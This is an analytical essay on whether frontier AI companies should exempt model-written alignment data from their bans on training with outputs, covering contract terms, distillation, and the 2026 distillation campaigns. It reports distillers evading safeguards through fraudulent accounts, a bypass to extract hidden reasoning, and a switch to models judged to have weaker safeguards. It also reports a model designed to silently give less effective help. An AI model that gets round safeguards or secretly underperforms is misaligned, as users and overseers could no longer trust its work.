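# Should alignment data made by frontier models be exempt from bans on training with their outputs?

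## What the restrictions say and which data are at issue

Frontier models are the most capable AI models on the market, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. The companies that sell access to them include an output-use restriction in their contracts, which bars customers from using a model's outputs to train a competing model. The restriction covers alignment training data as well as computer code and translations. Alignment training data is text that developers use to train a model to hold certain values, refuse harmful requests or behave honestly and safely. Frontier models now generate much of this data, and the question is whether the companies should exempt that portion from the restriction.

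Anthropic's own conduct shows why the question is awkward. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, set out the values and conduct that the company wants from Claude. Anthropic uses the document in Claude's training, and in January 2026 it released the full text under CC0, a legal tool by which a copyright holder waives its rights. Anyone may use the text for any purpose without asking. A rival company may edit it, print it or train its own model on it. But suppose the same rival asks Claude to write ten thousand short stories about an assistant that lives by the constitution. Anthropic's terms forbid the rival to train a competing model on those stories. (The constitution's list of authors includes "several Claude models", so Anthropic has already given away at least some text that Claude helped to write.)

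The stories matter because the constitution is short by the standards of training data. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put it at over 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the datasets that shape a model's conduct can run to many millions. Developers have to turn the principles into examples, and a frontier model does this quickly and well.

### How one model learns from another

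Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token slightly more likely. After pretraining, the model can continue almost any document but has no settled way of behaving. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically conversations in which an assistant behaves as the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can use alignment training data at any of these stages.

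Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its classic form the student learns to match the teacher's whole spread of probabilities over possible next tokens. A customer of a commercial model usually sees only the finished text, and so does something plainer: send the teacher a large pile of prompts, save the answers, and fine-tune the student on the pairs. If x is a prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, fine-tuning adjusts the student so as to lower

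−Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token of the answer, given everything before it. Nothing in that sum depends on what the answer is about. A developer who teaches a student to turn down a request for a poison recipe runs the same code as a developer who copies the teacher's skill at programming.

Developers have models write the examples partly to save money. A team of people can write a few thousand good demonstrations, while a model can write hundreds of thousands in a consistent style, including ones about situations too rare for anyone to have logged. It also spares people from reading and writing disturbing requests all day. Anthropic was already working this way in 2022, when it had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers against a written list of principles. The method needs a model that can apply a long statement of values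 to a particular person's situation, such as a nurse's or a landlord's. Frontier models do this best, so the developers of weaker models have the strongest reason to use them.

### The data

Alignment training data comes in several forms, and they differ in how much they contain besides values. The samples below are invented.

Value-teaching documents and stories explain or portray good conduct, usually with the reasons for it. One might run: "The scheduling assistant found that its forecasts for the ward were three weeks out of date. Nobody had noticed. It wrote to the manager that morning because she was about to set the weekend rota and would want to know first." The reasons matter a good deal. Askell and colleagues believe that training on even narrow behaviour can change a model's broader understanding of itself. Their example is a rule to always recommend professional help on emotional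 topics. A model that learns to follow this rule even when doing so doesn't help the person may conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person.

In advice dialogues, an assistant helps someone with a hard decision and has no reason to refuse. For example, a woman asks whether to tell her brother that their father has changed his will. The assistant asks what the father wanted kept private, points out that the brother will find out eventually, and offers to help her plan a conversation with her father first. A collection of such dialogues, or of the documents and stories above, is a value-teaching corpus.

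A refusal demonstration pairs a harmful request with an example of a model declining it well. For example, someone asks how to read a partner's messages in secret, and the sample answer is, "I won't help you get into her phone. If something between you is worrying you, I can help you work out how to raise it." Careful developers add similar but harmless requests, such as one from a parent who wants to set limits on a seven-year-old's tablet, so that the model being trained does not learn to refuse every question about somebody else's device.

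Preference data consists of pairs or rankings of answers, labeled to show which are better. For example, a man asks whether his business plan is sound. Answer A is praise for his energy, and answer B is a warning that the rent alone would take two thirds of his projected revenue. The label is "B". A developer can train a separate scoring model to predict such labels and use its scores in reinforcement learning, or can train the student directly to make B more likely relative to A. The frontier model may have written both answers or supplied only the label. Even a label of "B" from the model is an output under Anthropic's terms, which define outputs as the responses that its services generate.

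A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. In a safety reasoning trace, the model works out whether and how to help. For example, a model might write, "He wants to know how much of this painkiller is dangerous. He mentioned a night shift on a children's ward, so he is probably a nurse checking a chart. But he also said he was exhausted and alone. Give the threshold, and ask how he is." A student model trained on such traces learns from the teacher model's reasoning as well as its answers.

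Agent transcripts record a model at work with tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. For example, a user might ask an agent to free up disk space. The agent lists the largest folders and finds backups that it has permission to delete. It then reads the configuration of a nightly job, discovers that the job still needs the backups, and leaves them in place with a note to the user. A student model trained on thousands of such transcripts learns both caution and competent system administration.

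### The clauses

Anthropic's restriction on business customers is in section D.4 of its *Commercial Terms of Service*, and its help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* explains it. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) bind individuals, and its Services Agreement binds businesses. The wording below from the Services Agreement comes from the May 2025 text. OpenAI has replaced that text with a version effective from 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to online contracts. An August 2026 capture quoted in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* has the same sentence on ownership as the May 2025 text. Developers who build on Gemini accept Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026). xAI, the maker of the Grok models, now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), and its business customers accept the enterprise version of SpaceXSI's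 *Terms of Service* (2026).

| Text and date | What the customer may not do | Who owns the outputs | Written exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial terms, in force from each customer's acceptance | Access the service to build a competing product, including to train competing models; support a third party's attempt | The customer, subject to compliance with the terms | Express approval from Anthropic; the help page also allows classifiers, summarisers, search tools and the like |
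| OpenAI, business terms, May 2025 | Use output to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | The customer | Models that classify or organise data, if the customer does not distribute or sell them; fine-tuning of OpenAI's own models through its service |
| OpenAI, consumer terms, 1 January 2026 | Use output to develop models that compete with OpenAI; extract output automatically | The user | None |
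| Google, Gemini API terms, 23 March 2026 | Use the service to develop models that compete with it | Google claims no ownership | None |
| SpaceXSI, enterprise terms, 27 October 2026 | Train any AI system on output, or permit a third party to do so | The customer | Whatever the customer's order form permits |

SpaceXSI's clause for businesses is by far the broadest. A business that used Grok to label customer emails and trained a small spam filter on the labels would break it, even though the filter would not compete with Grok. An earlier consumer version of xAI's *Terms of Service* was narrower, barring individuals from distilling the service and from using its output to develop models that compete with xAI. The current consumer version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) leaves prohibited uses to a separate policy. xAI's community licence for downloaded Grok models also forbids training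 foundation models or general-purpose models on outputs, except for permitted fine-tuning of xAI's own materials, according to ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences.

Google may also have a broader rule. According to ConductAtlas, the general terms for all of Google's services prohibit using AI-generated content to develop third-party machine-learning models, but do not clearly define which content counts.

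DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the outlier. Its main models are open-weight, so anyone may download and run them. It released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a short and permissive software licence, and told developers that they were free to distil from it. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, reviewed the terms of dozens of AI tools in August 2026 and found no restriction on generated output in the MIT-licensed versions of R1, V3.2 and V4. An older DeepSeek licence, for the original V3 and for DeepSeek-Coder, does restrict some uses of output. For DeepSeek's hosted service, the foundation recorded that users own the outputs and must verify and label any they publish. The review, which is still a draft, does not settle whether customers of the hosted service may train on those outputs. It examined whether any limit follows the output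 to the people who receive it, and on that basis it also passed the public terms of OpenAI and Anthropic, which plainly restrict training.

So a developer can already have an open-weight DeepSeek model write stories based on Anthropic's constitution, then train a chatbot on them without violating anyone's terms. The output-use restriction only withholds the frontier model's skill at writing such stories. How much difference that skill makes is an empirical question, and much of the case for an exemption depends on the answer.

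### Owning, competing and asking permission

Under each of these contracts, the customer owns the output, or at least the company claims none of it. The customer can own the output and still be bound by a ban on training with it, because the companies transfer whatever rights they have, "if any", in return for a promise not to use the output in certain ways. Anthropic also makes the transfer subject to the customer's compliance with its terms, so a customer who trains a rival model on Claude's text may find its ownership of that text in dispute. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has no such condition on the transfer.

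None of the companies defines competition. Google gives its own developer services as examples of what a model must not compete with. OpenAI refers broadly to its "products and services", a category that grows with each launch. Anthropic is the most specific. Its help page lists general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended text generation among the prohibited uses, and sentiment analysis, content categorisation, summarisation, information extraction, semantic search and anomaly detection among the permitted ones. The page makes no exception for chatbots that nobody sells, so it apparently prohibits a university group from fine-tuning a small chat model on Claude's refusals as an experiment.

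The same help page seems inconsistent. Near the top, Anthropic prohibits customers from using its services to train or develop AI models without written permission. Further down, it allows them to train summarisers and classifiers and does not mention permission. But its list of prohibited uses includes "Using Outputs as training targets for models", which is how one would train a summariser on Claude's summaries. The sensible reading is that the ban depends on whether the customer's model competes with Anthropic and that the broader phrases are loosely drafted, but a cautious lawyer at a small company might not rely on it.

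OpenAI's exception for classifiers is narrower than Anthropic's. It covers models that mainly categorise or organise data, as long as the customer doesn't distribute them or make them commercially available. For example, a developer might have an OpenAI model write refusal demonstrations, use them to train a filter that spots dangerous requests, and then want to give the filter away. The exception would no longer apply once the filter was public, and whether the restriction applied would depend on whether the filter competes with OpenAI, which offers its own moderation models.

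The existing exceptions all depend on the model the customer is building or on what the company has agreed to in writing, not on the content of the data. Under Anthropic's terms, for example, a customer may use the same 20,000 refusal demonstrations to train a classifier but not a chatbot. An exemption for alignment data would therefore be a new kind of term, a standing exception for a whole category of data that customers could use without asking. Currently, customers can ask the company for written approval for one named use.

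Research gets no general exception either. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, collected in November 2025, clause by clause, starting with Anthropic's because they were the most comprehensive. It groups the rules into fifteen broad categories. Anthropic had terms in all fifteen, OpenAI in thirteen, Google in ten, DeepSeek in eight and xAI in seven. Only four categories appeared in all five sets: illegal activity, incitement to violence, child safety and abuse of the platform. Google's rules were hard to find because they were scattered over several documents.

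Training on outputs is not one of the fifteen categories, so the comparison doesn't show how the five companies differ on that. OpenAI, Google and xAI have also put new terms into effect since it was made. It is still useful here because it found that researchers often had to guess whether ordinary work, such as a psychology experiment that involves deception, fell within the rules. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would expressly permit genuine research under ethical oversight. Permission would depend on who is doing the work and why, so the addendum would help the university group with its small chat model but do little for a company that wants to ship a safer product.

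### From a customer to a developer who signed nothing

Suppose a university lab pays for access to Claude and has it write 20,000 refusal demonstrations. The lab uses them to train a filter for dangerous requests, which Anthropic's help page allows. It uploads the demonstrations to a public repository under a permissive licence, as researchers routinely do. A start-up that has never had an account with Anthropic downloads the file, fine-tunes a general-purpose chatbot on it and sells the chatbot. Has either the lab or the start-up broken any restriction?

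The start-up has built a competing model, but section D.4 restricts access to Anthropic's service, which the start-up has never used. It has also promised Anthropic nothing. The lab did access the service, but to build a filter, so the remaining question is whether it broke the rule against supporting a third party's attempt. The contract bars customers from supporting others in accessing the service to compete, and the lab could reply that the start-up never accessed it. The help page more broadly bans supporting anyone who uses outputs to train a competing model. It is unclear whether an upload addressed to nobody in particular counts as support.

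The lab's position changes if it uses a different teacher model. SpaceXSI's customers agree not to permit any third party to train on output, so a lab that published Grok's refusals without conditions would very probably breach that agreement as soon as it uploaded them. Google makes customers responsible for the use of generated content "by anyone you share it with". OpenAI's wording is more favourable to someone who downloads the data. Its May 2025 agreement defines output as what the service returns for the customer's own input, and adds that responses generated for other users are not the customer's output. Even a start-up with an OpenAI account could therefore argue that a downloaded file is not its output and that the restriction does not cover it.

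The Apache Software Foundation's draft review also tends to support this reading. It examined whether open-source projects could accept code written with AI tools, and looked for conditions that still apply to output after it is passed on. It found none for ordinary generated text in the public terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Gemini API. The terms of Lovable, an app-building tool, ban training competing models, but the review classed this as an obligation on the user, not on those who receive the user's code. Meta's licence for Llama 4 restricts the use of outputs to improve other models, and the reviewers told contributors not to rely on it without asking first. Although the review concerns code contributions rather than training data and predates SpaceXSI's October 2026 terms, it is a careful reading by people with no stake in the distillation dispute.

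Each handover weakens the company's control over the data. The lab that generated the data is bound by contract, and the company knows who it is. The contract binds the start-up little or not at all, though the law may give the company some other claim. If the lab forgot to mention Claude in the file's description, the start-up may not even know where the text came from. An exemption would therefore mainly benefit those who now read and obey the terms, such as university labs and companies with legal departments, because developers who use whatever they find in public repositories are largely doing so already.

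There are four positions on what the companies should do. Supporters of an exemption want a standing exception for alignment training data, so that developers can train on a frontier model's refusals or stories without asking permission. Defenders of the restriction want to keep it for all outputs, with written permission for those who apply. Opponents of any restriction want the companies to let customers train on any outputs they have paid for, whether or not they concern safety. Advocates of a middle course want the companies to publish selected safety datasets under stated terms of use and keep the ban for everything else.

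## The case for an exemption

Few people have explicitly argued that companies should exempt alignment training data from the output-use restriction. Many more have argued that AI developers should share their safety work in general, and supporters of an exemption build on those arguments. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), for example, argues that a developer who learns of a new risk can tighten its own safety policies, and that regular reporting could bring AI closer to aviation's practices. But this literature is mostly about methods, test results and incidents, which a company can share without changing its terms on outputs. Supporters infer from it that a company should also let a rival train on outputs such as Claude's refusals, and they have to defend that inference separately.

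### Safety as a public good

In economics, a public good is something that nobody can be kept from using, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A stable climate is a standard example. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues ask how far AI safety fits this description.

Alignment data isn't used up when a developer trains on it, so a file of 20,000 refusal demonstrations is as useful to the tenth developer as to the first. Its owner can still keep others out, by contract or by never publishing it, which makes the file what economists call a club good, like a subscription journal. The public good is the lower chance of serious accidents that the file helps to produce. Blomquist and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that the tools for making AI safe may be excludable even where the safety isn't. An exemption would remove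 one of the restrictions on who can use the tools.

Accidents harm people other than the developer who causes them. Suppose a small company's agent wipes a hospital's patient records. The patients suffer first, but then other hospitals cancel trials with uninvolved companies, and legislators write rules that bind the whole industry. A small company that trains its agent to check before deleting therefore also protects its competitors and many people it will never deal with.

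The company pays for all of that training but gets only part of the benefit, so it does less than would be best for everyone. It also has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that markets may provide too little AI safety, but they don't recommend policies. Supporters of an exemption are the ones who apply that conclusion to contract terms.

### An example with invented numbers

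Suppose ten companies develop chatbots, and one of them owns a frontier model. Each of the other nine could train its chatbot on a good value-teaching corpus. This would be worth $4 million to the company that does it, in failures avoided and customers kept. It would also be worth $0.5 million to each of the nine other chatbot companies, including the frontier model's owner, because accidents that damage the whole industry would become rarer. The total benefit would be 4 + 9 × 0.5 = $8.5 million for each company that trains on the corpus, excluding any benefit to the public. Whether a company goes ahead depends on what the corpus costs to make.

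| How the company makes the corpus | Cost | Net gain to the company | Does it go ahead? | Net gain to all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff and a weak model | $6m | −$2m | No | None, though $2.5m was available |
| A good open-weight model | $3m | $1m | Yes | $5.5m |
| The frontier model, under an exemption | $1m | $3m | Yes | $7.5m |

If the first row describes the companies under the ban, an exemption moves all nine to the last row, for a joint gain of 9 × 7.5 = $67.5 million. They would gain more if one of them made the corpus and published it, since they would then pay the $1 million only once, but each would prefer that another company paid.

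The frontier company itself gains only $0.5 million from each rival that trains on the corpus, leaving aside what it charges for the use of its model. If it also loses $2 million in sales to each rival that the exemption strengthens, it will refuse to grant one. Yet the ten companies together would still be $5.5 million better off per rival, even if none of them picked up the lost sales. Supporters can therefore argue that frontier companies will keep the restriction for longer than is good for the industry, and that outsiders should press them to change it.

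The middle row is a problem for supporters. If an open-weight model can write an equally good corpus for $3 million, the nine companies will make one anyway, and the exemption saves each of them $2 million without making any chatbot safer. DeepSeek already permits distillation of R1, so the case for an exemption holds only if frontier models write better alignment data than the best models with permissive terms, and if that better data produces safer students.

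### What developers do with cheaper safety

The example also assumes that cheap alignment data makes a company's product safer, but the company might use the improvement to move faster instead. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models a race in which each developer trades safety against performance. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at any given level of performance, so a developer under competitive pressure can build a more capable system at the same risk as before. Economists call this risk compensation, and it also occurs among cyclists who wear helmets. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app, describes cases in which competition eliminates the whole benefit. Total risk can even rise, though only under restrictive assumptions.

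The worry about alignment data is that a developer could download a set of refusals, pass the safety tests its customers ask for and ship six months early. In the model, this is less of a problem with the most reckless developers. A developer that ignores safety is already building the most capable system it can, so safer training simply lowers the risk. A moderately careful developer is more worrying because it was limiting performance for the sake of safety and could now limit it less. A set of refusal demonstrations looks like a small safety improvement, and Modeling Cooperation points out that small improvements may encourage such developers to take more risk, while only the largest are sure to help.

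### Publishing methods and keeping the data

A frontier company could also help its rivals by publishing its methods while keeping the ban on training with its outputs. Anthropic has partly done this by releasing Claude's constitution. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, urges states to publish their alignment code, training procedures and evaluations. It argues that these do not help anyone train a bigger model, so a state gives up "one second of lead time" and moves the doomsday clock back ten minutes. Publishing them would not require a state or company to grant anyone the right to train on outputs.

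Supporters can reply that the essay itself requires that third parties be able to reproduce the results, and that publishing a procedure is not always enough for this. If the procedure begins by having a frontier model write stories, a rival cannot run that step without breaking the terms, and a weaker model will probably write worse stories.

Another objection is that safety work can also advance capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warned that safety work can sometimes hasten the dangers it is meant to prevent, and asked researchers to report its effects on general capabilities as well as on safety. Blomquist and colleagues think this overlap gives countries a reason to keep some safety tools private. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* accepts the point and proposes removing the details that help with capabilities. Where that is impossible, it would accept a small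 boost to capabilities, because the alternative is for everyone to work on alignment in secret. The equivalent for data would be to exempt refusals and stories but not reasoning traces and agent transcripts. Experiments would be needed to show whether the exempted data improves capabilities only slightly.

### Turning the companies' reason around

Anthropic defends its restriction partly on safety grounds, warning on its help page that "safety controls may be lost" when people train new models on Claude's outputs without the company's oversight. Supporters of an exemption can answer that the ban makes this more likely. A developer who trains only on Claude's programming answers gets a capable model whose training data contains no examples of Claude refusing a request. Refusals and stories about good conduct are the outputs most likely to restore the missing controls, but the restriction covers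 them too. The blog post *They train on you* comes close to this argument, contending that a company really concerned about safety would make alignment accessible to everyone who builds models. However, an exemption would go further than the open research and published techniques the post asks for.

Anthropic gave a similar reason in its June 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5. In a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the company worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Supporters of an exemption say that if Anthropic is worried about missing safeguards, it should help supply them. Anthropic also announced technical limits on the model, partly to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". In saying so, it comes close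 to admitting that the terms mainly restrain developers who were willing to follow them.

Weaker models seem to need the help. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 26 proprietary models with 46 open-weight ones. The median violation rate was 23.7% for the proprietary models and 72.8% for the open-weight ones. Training data is only one possible cause of the gap. A model's age probably matters too, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old proprietary model, had a rate of 93.3%.

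Anthropic has a good reply to the argument from lost controls. Its safeguards include testing before release, several layers of protection and continuous monitoring, and a file of refusals supplies none of these. A start-up could fine-tune on 20,000 of Claude's refusals, advertise its chatbot as safe and never test it. An exemption would therefore not be enough to ensure safety, though the chatbot may still be better with the refusals than without them. The supporters' argument also does not address Anthropic's commercial reason for the ban, which is that it does not want customers to use its investment to build direct competitors.

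### What outside researchers do instead

Researchers who build their own models can either breach the terms or generate data with a model that may be weaker. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of Japanese models trained from scratch, gives the fullest first-hand account of complying with the terms. The team avoids making training data with GPT, Claude or Llama because of their terms. It also reads the papers and documentation behind public datasets and rejects any dataset it finds was made with the help of one of these models, even if the dataset has a permissive licence.

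This caution made some extra work for the team. FineWeb-Edu is a public collection of educational web pages, chosen by a filter trained on a Llama model's ratings. Liu and colleagues had an open model, Qwen3-32B, rate the same 450,000 pages that Llama had rated. They then trained a new filter and ran it over 24.5 billion documents, which took 128 specialised chips about a day and a half. But the team did succeed in making a substitute, and the data had nothing to do with alignment. The obstacle was also specific to Llama's licence, which has naming rules and extra conditions for widely used products.

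In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe making alignment data for Apertus, an open model from a group led by Swiss public institutions. They found that a public safety dataset contained refusals of harmless requests and some harmful answers to dangerous ones. They had GPT-OSS-120B-Safeguard, an open-weight model from OpenAI, write new answers and a Qwen model check them. They cite the dataset's faults, rather than contractual restrictions, as their reason. Their experience supports the claim that good refusal data is hard to find, but it also suggests that a careful team can make its own without an exemption.

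An earlier report from the same project, *Apertus* (2025), tested the effect of using only permissively licensed data. Removing datasets with unsuitable licences from a fine-tuning mixture lowered the model's average score by 5.8%. However, the report's table of thirteen scores shows that two versions of one knowledge test account for the whole loss, and the total of the other eleven barely changed. The filter also removed datasets for other reasons, such as bans on commercial use, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of output-use restrictions.

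*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a small Tamil-language model, describes a compromise in which Claude, GPT and Gemini could plan the work, write code and write the user's side of training conversations, while open-weight models wrote the assistant's replies. It isn't clear that this satisfies the contracts, because Anthropic's clause covers any access to its service to build a competing product, whichever side of the conversation Claude writes. The developers also disclose that they had trained on two public Tamil datasets made with frontier models, and say they are seeking legal review.

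None of these accounts describes a team abandoning, delaying or withholding alignment research because of the ban. Published accounts of that kind are hard to find, which weakens the supporters' case. Their scarcity doesn't prove that the ban is harmless, since people rarely write up projects they never started, and anyone who ignored the terms has good reason not to say so.

The evidence of hesitation is better for a related restriction. Anthropic originally designed Claude Fable 5 to give less effective help with developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay by a safety researcher, says that almost none of the writer's friends in the field could tell whether the limits applied to their work, and that they were extremely hesitant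 to use the model. Anthropic made the limits visible within two days but kept them, according to The Next Web (2026). The restriction covered help with research rather than training on outputs, but it shows how a vague rule can deter many more people than it targets.

Fable 5 also has a filter that passes requests suspected of distillation to a weaker model. A researcher with a contractual right to collect 20,000 refusals might still trigger it. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* is a template policy for companies that invite outsiders to test their AI systems. Companies that adopt it exempt good-faith research from conflicting terms of service and promise not to sue researchers for getting around technical controls. The policy covers testing a company's system and reporting the results, so an exemption for alignment data would need its own wording. It would also need a way for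 approved requests to pass the filter.

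## The case for keeping the restriction

Defenders of the restriction first argue that a company can't monitor or control how people use a model that another developer trained on its outputs. Anthropic can see how customers use Claude and close the account of someone who uses it to write malware, but it can do neither for another developer's model trained on Claude's outputs. Anthropic's help page lists this lack of visibility and the loss of safety controls as separate risks.

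Lost oversight is a weaker reason to restrict alignment data than other outputs. Anthropic also can't monitor models built without Claude, or models that other developers have trained on the constitution, which it released for anyone to use. Lost oversight matters when Claude's outputs have made the other model more dangerous. A million programming answers might well do that, but refusals would do so only through capability leakage, in which a model gains general skill from data shared only for safety.

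The companies also want to protect their investment. Anthropic compares itself to other software providers, who don't expect customers to use a service to undermine it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) calls unauthorised distillation a form of intellectual property theft. OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the capabilities of American labs, according to a memo described in the Taipei Times (2026).

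The national security case is mostly about China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that foreign developers could copy Claude's abilities without its safeguards and build them into military, intelligence and surveillance systems. It also argues that distillation lets Chinese developers narrow the gap despite export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips to China. Policymakers then see the rapid progress and conclude that the controls have failed, when in Anthropic's view much of the progress came from American models. In a memo reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios similarly said that distillers could deliberately strip out security protocols and undercut the US market with cheap products that look comparable on selected tests.

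### The campaigns of 2026

On 12 February, Google described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that seemed meant to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed nearly four fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax, about a fifth to Moonshot and about 1% to DeepSeek.

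Anthropic then wrote to US lawmakers in June about Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. In the letter, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers seven developers and gives five totals, which add up to about 190 million exchanges.

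| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | What it was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) | Reasoning, grading of answers, "censorship-safe" replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total | Agentic coding, tool use |
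| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million (May to July) | Reasoning, software engineering, long agent tasks |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) | Reasoning, grading and cleaning of training data, cyber skills |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) | Coding sessions, grading of answers |

The seventh developer, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. The totals cover different periods, and some include requests from the developers' own customers. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded such requests to Claude and kept at least some of the answers for training.

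On 30 September OpenAI made its own accusation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which described an operation, first seen in early July, to extract the reasoning that its models hide from users. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence for this. According to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, OpenAI said in November that it was closing thousands of linked accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands, and asked Congress for legislation.

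Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the companies in September 2026 with a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. They accused six developers, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not named, and called distillation the core of their strategy. Some of the detail looks careless, since the agencies say DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025. Still, large-scale copying of American models almost certainly happened, because several companies reported it separately and Anthropic traced some accounts to individual researchers.

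### Was anyone after safety data?

Hardly any of the reported targets were safety data. Developers who run thousands of false accounts want the teacher model's most valuable skills, which are reasoning, coding and tool use. They seem to regard refusals as a nuisance. Zhipu first tried to collect cyber skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, but gave up because the safeguards interfered. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

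DeepSeek's February campaign produced the closest thing to safety data. Its operators had Claude write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as ones about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic thinks this was probably meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics. This is alignment data in the ordinary sense, because it trains a model to hold certain values and avoid certain requests, but few supporters of an exemption would want to help with that training.

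Three other overlaps matter more for how widely an exemption could reach. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi all used Claude to grade answers, which is also how a developer makes preference data. Reasoning traces were the main prize in several campaigns, and a trace about whether to answer a nurse's question still shows a student how Claude reasons. The agencies' list of what DeepSeek distilled also includes creative writing and "coach/assistant capabilities", which are close in form to value-teaching stories and advice dialogues. Refusal demonstrations have no obvious counterpart on any of these lists. (Moonshot and DeepSeek probably picked up some refusals by accident, since a few of their customers must have asked for things that Claude declines.)

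So the campaigns are good evidence for a ban on copying reasoning and agent transcripts, but little evidence for a ban on copying refusals. Anthropic's September report describes a broader risk. In the company's own experiments, distilling a frontier model brought a student model closer to dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contained little on those subjects. If the same is true of ordinary safety data, a dataset on harmless topics could still help a student model gain dangerous capabilities.

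### Security and sales

A sceptic can read the security case as a patriotic justification for protecting commercial interests, and some of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's terms permit or forbid uses based on whether the customer's model competes with Claude, not whether it is dangerous. Google says that distillation attacks do not typically threaten average users, and that the risk falls mainly on developers and service providers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) quotes a June letter in which Anthropic made a commercial objection as well as a security one, complaining that the attacks would turn American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors".

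Distillation is also an ordinary technique. Anthropic acknowledges that frontier labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. When Anthropic made its accusations in February, Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry statement from Nvidia, warns policymakers not to confuse legitimate methods such as distillation with misappropriation. Nvidia has an interest in the matter because it sells chips to the developers of open models.

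The companies can fairly reply that a self-serving reason may still be true. The general-purpose models that compete with Claude could also help someone write malware, so a clause against competing models covers most of what a clause against dangerous models would. Zhipu's interest in cyber skills suggests that the danger is real. People outside the industry make the same argument, though not always from independent evidence. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies were attacking American models, but his written testimony relies on the American companies' own reports.

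Even if the companies are sincere, their security case is against illicit distillation rather than an exemption for alignment data. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as an industrial-scale, covert campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation. A Swiss university that openly collects 20,000 refusals does not fit that definition. Anthropic also refuses to sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, and could keep that rule while exempting alignment data for everybody else. Chinese developers could still download whatever the university published. Whether that is bad for security depends on whether the data makes their models more capable or only better behaved.

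### Claiming a good purpose

One objection is that an exemption would give anyone caught collecting outputs an excuse. Anthropic now needs to show only that a customer used Claude's text to train a competing model. With an exemption, it might also have to argue about what the text was for.

The excuse would be of little use to the developers in the table, who used false identities and would not have argued over the wording of a contract. Uren doubts that the US government can stop them in any case. The resellers who supply them also serve students, professors and programmers in China, and would stay in business even if nobody distilled anything. OpenAI aims only to make copied data scarcer, slower to collect and more expensive.

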